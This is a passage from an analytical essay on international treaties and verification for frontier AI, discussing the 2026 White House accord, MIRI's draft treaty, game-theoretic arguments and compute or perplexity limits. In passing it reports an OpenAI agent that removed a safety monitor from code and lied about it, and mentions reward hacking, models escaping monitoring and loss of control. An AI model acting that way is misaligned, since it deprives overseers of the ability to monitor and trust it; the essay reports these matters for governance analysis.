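Some of the signatories evidently want more than promises. The leaders of Canada, Finland and Norway were among 22 who asked UN members in September to explore an institution that could "enable verification", according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement is also not binding, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it.

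### A "morally binding" accord

In late September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump called it "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the pact compels nobody to do anything and leaves the AI companies with the same commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead. It was written by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. That committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The pact says that "we believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so nobody can show that a company without them has broken a commitment. The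 word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

Hume would have agreed with much of this criticism. He held that people who make a promise stake their trustworthiness on keeping it, and a company that says only that it believes it should have audits has not clearly done that. So even on a conventionalist account like his, the accord morally binds the companies to little more than attending meetings.

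The accord is domestic, so the companies that signed it are subject to a government. Congress could require audits and punish companies that skip them, which nobody can do to the United States and China. Hobbes's remedy, a sovereign that enforces agreements, is therefore available, but the head of the government signed the accord and left the companies to police themselves.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

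A conventionalist can see these commitments as the start of a practice, which Hume would have expected to grow slowly. If officials meet every few months and tell each other about accidents, each side may come to expect reports from the other and resent it when one does not come.

An enforcement theorist will answer that states lose nothing by making these statements. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a state that intends to build the weapon gets 3 if the other state holds back, but only 2 if the other builds too. A state therefore wants the other to hold back whether or not it plans to build, and will promise restraint either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that the listener learns nothing from such a promise. In laboratory games, people often cooperate more after exchanging promises like this, though this effect is less reliable when a liar would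 gain from being believed.

Governments sometimes refuse to sign international statements, which would be odd if signing had no consequences. Britain and the United States turned down a mild summit declaration in 2025, and the United States also stayed out of the Paris Call. They must have thought that signing would commit them to something, or at least give critics something to quote. An enforcement theorist can reply that they feared their own voters or companies rather than other states, which may be true of the United States.

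Later conduct would be better evidence than any of these texts, but only where keeping a commitment requires sacrifice and nobody would punish a lapse. If the United States told China about an accident that China would probably never have traced, that would be hard to explain by enforcement. But if each government reported only what the other had already discovered, the channel would add little to what fear of exposure could achieve alone.

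Companies could provide similar evidence. Suppose OpenAI or Anthropic delayed a valuable product because outside evaluators had not finished, while Google released a rival product without waiting. The Paris Call has no penalties, so fear of one could not explain the delay, though the company might be worried about lawsuits or its customers. If the other signatories abandoned outside testing after one skipped it, that would fit either account, because conventions also collapse when people stop expecting others to keep them. It would be more telling if the others publicly criticised the company that skipped it and continued with outside testing.

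The incident channel will also have to outlast the officials who set it up. Its predecessor held one meeting and then lapsed when a new president took office. The next change of president is due in January 2029, and a serious dispute over Taiwan or computer chips could come sooner. If officials kept using the channel during such a dispute, even though cutting contact would be popular at home, that would be good evidence that the two governments had formed a useful habit.

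## Proposed treaties on frontier AI and what they rely on

No commitment governments have made so far would stop anyone from training a more capable AI system. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published the most detailed proposal for a treaty that would. MIRI argues that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think might take decades. They concede that there is no political will for such a treaty yet.

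### A draft for states that distrust each other

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections.

The draft limits the computation that goes into training an AI system, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

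| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report all code and data first, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The ban covers training runs smaller than those leading developers had already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could keep running models like it, but nobody could train a new one at that scale.

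Inspectors can check these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would have to declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and place it in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because few companies make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors.

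The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but that if the treaty limited only computation, AI could keep improving through better methods. Each state would punish violators at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers.

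A state suspected of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the others would promise not to treat this as aggression. States outside the coalition would face the same threat. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters.

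Scher and colleagues expect each of the two leading powers to assume that the other is hiding chips. The technical body must therefore share everything it learns with both governments, and both also run their own intelligence operations.

But the draft is weakest between the United States and China, the two states whose distrust it is meant to overcome. A short-notice search of a suspected site requires the Council's consensus, so either state could block a search of its own territory. Either could also stop the Council from finding that it had broken the treaty. Smaller states would have something like Hume's magistrates over them, while the United States and China would judge their own cases. The two would have to restrain each other with satellites, spies and the threat of retaliation, much as they would without a treaty.

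The clause on force has a similar problem. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it would be relying on China's promise not to retaliate, but a government that trusted China that much would have little need to bomb the data centre. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which covers self-defence against an armed attack. Many international lawyers would deny that training an AI system is such an attack.

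### A race that nobody should want to win

*The Manhattan Trap* is much more hopeful about enforcement. It starts by assuming, as people who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

On those assumptions, racing is dangerous in three ways. A nuclear-armed rival that believed it was losing might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The winner might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat any army. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. A government that cares most about survival should therefore prefer joint restraint to winning the race.

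*The Manhattan Trap* illustrates this with an assurance game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state then does better by holding back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will too, compared with 67 per cent in the earlier assurance game. This low threshold is why the paper can say that verification may be "far from perfect", and that fear of the conflict a race would bring may be all the enforcement a treaty needs.

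The result depends on joint restraint being worth much more than winning. Suppose a government values its present situation at 100 and a catastrophe at 0, and thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe even if nobody else races. If success would be worth 105, racing has an expected value of 94.5, so the government prefers joint restraint. If success would be worth 120, the expected value rises to 108, and the government would race even with proof that its rival had stopped. The break-even value of success is about 111, or 200 if the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent.

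Whether states are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they think the winner of a race would gain and how sure they are that the winner would survive. *The Manhattan Trap* keeps the gain small by assuming that states want security, not expansion. That assumption is fair when answering someone who justifies a race as self-defence, but it doesn't cover a government that hopes to dominate its neighbours or one that expects superintelligence to cure most diseases.

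Scher and colleagues insist on inspectors and air strikes even though they call the incentives to cheat "illusory", since they expect the winner to die along with everyone else. The two proposals therefore largely agree about what a well-informed government should want, but differ on whether every government will be well informed. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes for the sake of argument that every government will be, while the MIRI draft reserves force for governments that wrongly expect to benefit from cheating. In MIRI's view, a treaty that 190 states kept would still fail if one other state built superintelligence.

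*The Manhattan Trap* describes how a sensible government could race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back, and regards both outcomes as equally disastrous. Racing is then the smaller risk. A treaty would change the decision if it brought the 20 per cent below 10, and evidence that China was not building one could do that. Scher and colleagues write that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. It may well make a government want one, though that government would still not stop alone.

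### What inspectors could observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared data centres are used as their owners say and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. The first task is easier in principle, because a state can open a data centre to inspectors, but visits to it cannot prove that the state has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main difficulties.

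Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to identify six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Source of evidence | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record of what the chips have run | Basic versions exist, but hard security problems remain |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared work | Needs research and testing |
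| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what a state has declared | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Already in use, with uncertain results |

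Several layers help because one may catch what another misses. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch seven out of eight. But the layers would not be fully independent. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the same employees being willing to talk, so a government that frightens its engineers weakens both.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in a system for verifying AI agreements. A determined government could currently defeat the technical layers of that system, so a treaty signed today would have to rely mostly on people. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the MIRI draft treaty covers any cluster of more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues think the largest data centres are easy to find and the smallest are very hard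 to detect.

The research ban would be even harder to check, because developing an idea may not require a large building or special equipment. Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to advance frontier AI. Interviewing that many people is practical, but governments would have to monitor scientists for years.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China already require some self-reporting by companies, but says that this cannot replace outside checks.

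Inspectors may also learn too much, which Coe and Vaynman gave as the reason arms control is rare. Cryptography may solve part of this problem. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. China could then show that a training run had stayed below a limit without handing over the model.

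*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about protecting secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argued that arms control works best when the military form of a technology is easy to tell from the civilian form, and when the technology is not widely used in the rest of the economy. *The Manhattan Trap* says that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet have any civilian users. This is doubtful, because the companies that say they are trying to build superintelligence use the same data centres to train their most capable models, which they sell to the public.

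Anthropic has already allowed something close to an inspection. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview its staff. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed a good deal from the published report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained that saying exactly what had caused the speed-up would show others how to go faster. Rival governments would have the same worry about each other's inspectors, who might not be invited as METR was.

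Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Joint work has practical value because a monitoring device that only American engineers have examined will not reassure the Chinese.

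### What a limit should count

Computation is convenient to limit because it leaves physical traces, but developers can achieve more with the same amount each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three annually. A system that takes 10²⁴ operations when a treaty begins would take about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. If the limit stayed the same, a developer who complied with it after three years could build a system that would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start.

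The clusters that inspectors need to watch shrink at the same rate. If the trend continued long enough, home computers would become powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

One such threshold has already become outdated. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no known model had reached. In 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than that, some of them much less. Even if President Trump had not revoked the order, it would not have covered most of the new models from one of the world's leading developers.

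The MIRI draft deals with this by letting the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, or longer if the Council agreed, and through the ban on research, which is meant to slow the trend itself. The threshold would therefore last only as long as the research ban worked, and that ban is the part of the treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check.

Developers have also proposed limiting capability directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, the model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 have shown what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in mathematics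 and cybersecurity. He expects more such capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity leaves out too much. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan gave for OpenAI's older models, with capability scored on an index that Anthropic uses internally:

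| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan added that developers could easily game the measure once it became a target, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

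Perplexity corrects the main fault of a compute threshold, because it stays the same when a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with less computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes a METR researcher who preferred it to computation for this reason, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. But thezvi also points out that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture.

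Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, like the degrees on a thermometer. The lack of such a scale would be a serious problem for a treaty that limited the speed of progress, but a treaty that capped capability could work without one as long as its measure ranked models in the right order. Kaplan's figures suggest that perplexity cannot always rank them correctly.

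Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published because they come from tests on the company's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. A shared test would need a custodian that every developer trusted to keep the questions secret.

Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and outside auditors based inside companies. He would also make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. Inspectors would learn more from these checks than from a count of operations, but they would need much closer access. A treaty between rivals would probably need both a limit on computation, which outsiders can observe, and tests of finished models to warn when that limit has become too loose. The MIRI draft allows the technical body to test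 models trained within the limits for this purpose.

### Locks, obedient agents and an agreed end

Governments could also build a treaty's limits into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would work only while several governments kept renewing their licences, and switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Their draft requires neither. They cite estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to be governed remotely.

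Such hardware would bind a state in the motivational sense, as chains would have kept Mackie's soldiers at their posts. It would change what the state did, whatever its government wanted. The legal duty would remain, because governments would still have to install the locks and not tamper with them. They would also have to trust whoever made the chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with security features in chips, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of verification equipment to enforce the rules. Otherwise a government might use its switch to win an unrelated dispute.

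Some legal scholars have suggested building AI agents that refuse to break treaties. An agent managing a data centre, for example, would not start a training run above the agreed limit, even if a minister ordered it to. This design mainly serves the legal sense of "bind", since it builds a state's treaty duties into its daily work. It would change the state's conduct only if the government could not give the job to a different agent. The other parties would need to check that, and would face the same problems of access as before.

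The agents would also have to be reliable, which present ones are not. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Developers who could build agents that reliably obeyed a treaty would have solved much of the problem that makes the treaty necessary. Even a reliable agent would still need someone to define vague terms. The MIRI draft forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and two governments could train their agents to interpret that phrase quite differently.

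A third design is to agree in advance on what would end the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions including a field of safety research with years of successes, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. OpenAI's proposal also lets developers pass each limit once they have shown adequate safeguards. But Reuters pointed out, in a report cited by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), that the proposal did not specify the first milestone or who would verify it.

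Exit conditions also matter mainly in the legal sense, because they settle how long the duty lasts. They may also affect motives, since a government will more readily accept a burden that can end. Conditions work better than a fixed date. If everyone knew that the limits would expire on 1 January 2040, a state would have little cooperation left to lose by cheating in December 2039. The others would foresee this and trust it less in November, and trust would weaken in earlier months for the same reason. An uncertain end avoids that problem, but each side would still want to be ready to race as the conditions came close to being met. A jointly monitored project would help, because the limits would then be followed by shared work instead of an open race.

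### A danger that governments judge differently

Hume held that the duty to keep treaties is stronger when states need each other more, and later writers argued that nuclear weapons had strengthened it. If superintelligence could kill everyone, the duty to keep a treaty against it should be about as strong as a duty can be, but governments might not agree that superintelligence is that dangerous.

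Suppose two governments both value the present at 100, success at 120 and catastrophe at 0. The first thinks that building superintelligence carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the expected value of racing is 90, and it will hold back if the other does. The second puts the risk at 10 per cent, so the expected value is 108, and it will race whatever the other does. Inspectors could prove to the second government that its rival was complying, but that would not change its decision, whereas evidence about the danger might. Baker and colleagues think that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or a convincing experiment could create a consensus, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did about nuclear war.

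On Hume's account, people form a convention only when they see that they would gain from it, so a danger that nobody recognises cannot support one. If the danger is real, a sceptical government has an interest in restraint, but no reason to act on an interest it cannot see. The moral obligation also depends on recognition, because people disapprove of a breach when they see the harm in it. A public that thinks the danger is imaginary will not blame its leaders for ignoring it, and may praise them for winning the AI race.

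A shared danger strengthens the obligation only as far as states share the belief in it, and there are some signs that they are starting to. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss the idea that September. They agreed instead on a dialogue and an incident channel, so they have not yet accepted a limit, whatever they believe about the danger.

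Disagreement about the reason for a treaty matters less once a state has signed. Hume held that an insincere promise still binds, so a government that privately doubts the reason must still keep the treaty, even though it may have joined to get chips or to please an ally. But its natural obligation, which comes from its own interest in complying, would be weak, and it would be the first to claim that changed circumstances released it.

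Cohen could make the stronger claim that a government taking a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone wrongs the billions of people in other countries who have not agreed to that risk. On his view, some moral rules hold between states without any convention, and a rule against gambling with other people's lives is plausibly one of them. A sincere mistake about the risk might partly excuse the government, unless it had refused to look at the evidence. This explains better than Hume's account why a reckless state would be doing wrong, but it gives other states no more reason to expect that state to stop.

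### A cap that preserves a lead

Cohen also held that an agreement can be unjust even if everyone gains from it. A cap on training is open to this objection because it leaves existing models in use. A country whose companies already own the best models could keep selling them, while a country without any could never train its own. Non-nuclear states have made much the same objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The objection is somewhat weaker for AI, since anyone can download many existing models.

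Scher and colleagues consider the unfairness to the United States, and list the loss of its lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The cap would keep American companies from making the advances they expected and their rivals from catching up. But the leaders did more than anyone else to create the danger that the cap reduces, and Cohen's objection to unequal terms is strongest in such cases.

The draft's institutions also raise the question of fairness. The Council can amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who may only make recommendations. Another version of the proposal, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members. Each council member has one vote, and a majority can order an inspection. Under Rawls's test, someone who did not know which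 country he would represent would surely choose the larger council. But neither China nor the United States could then block a search of its own territory, which is a good reason to doubt that either would join.

Sharing the benefits might make a cap both fairer and easier to keep. The MIRI draft provides for limited sharing. Only members could buy and use AI chips, under supervision, but they would need the owners' permission to use models that others had trained.

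Suppose states A and B each value the reduced danger at 50. A gives up future models worth 5 to it, and B, which was catching up, gives up models worth 45. A therefore gains 45 from the treaty and B gains 5. If A lets B use A's existing models, A might lose 10 and B might gain 30, because running a model for one more customer is much cheaper than developing one. Each would then gain 35 overall.

B would lose seven times as much as before if the treaty collapsed, so in Hume's terms its natural obligation would be much stronger. B would have a reason to comply even if it came to doubt the danger. Neither side would need inspectors to check that A was providing access, since B would know at once if A cut it off. A could also withdraw access if B broke the treaty, a kind of penalty that Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting.

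However, the arrangement would make B depend on A. If A could cut off B's hospitals and banks during a dispute about fishing, B would have a good reason to develop its own models in secret. Scher and colleagues suggest that states worried about withdrawals could place key AI equipment in third countries. This might also protect B if the hosts were willing to refuse A's demands. B would also want a say in when the cap ends. Under the MIRI draft, lifting it would require the consensus of the Council, so A could keep its lead for as long as it liked by finding that the conditions had not been met.
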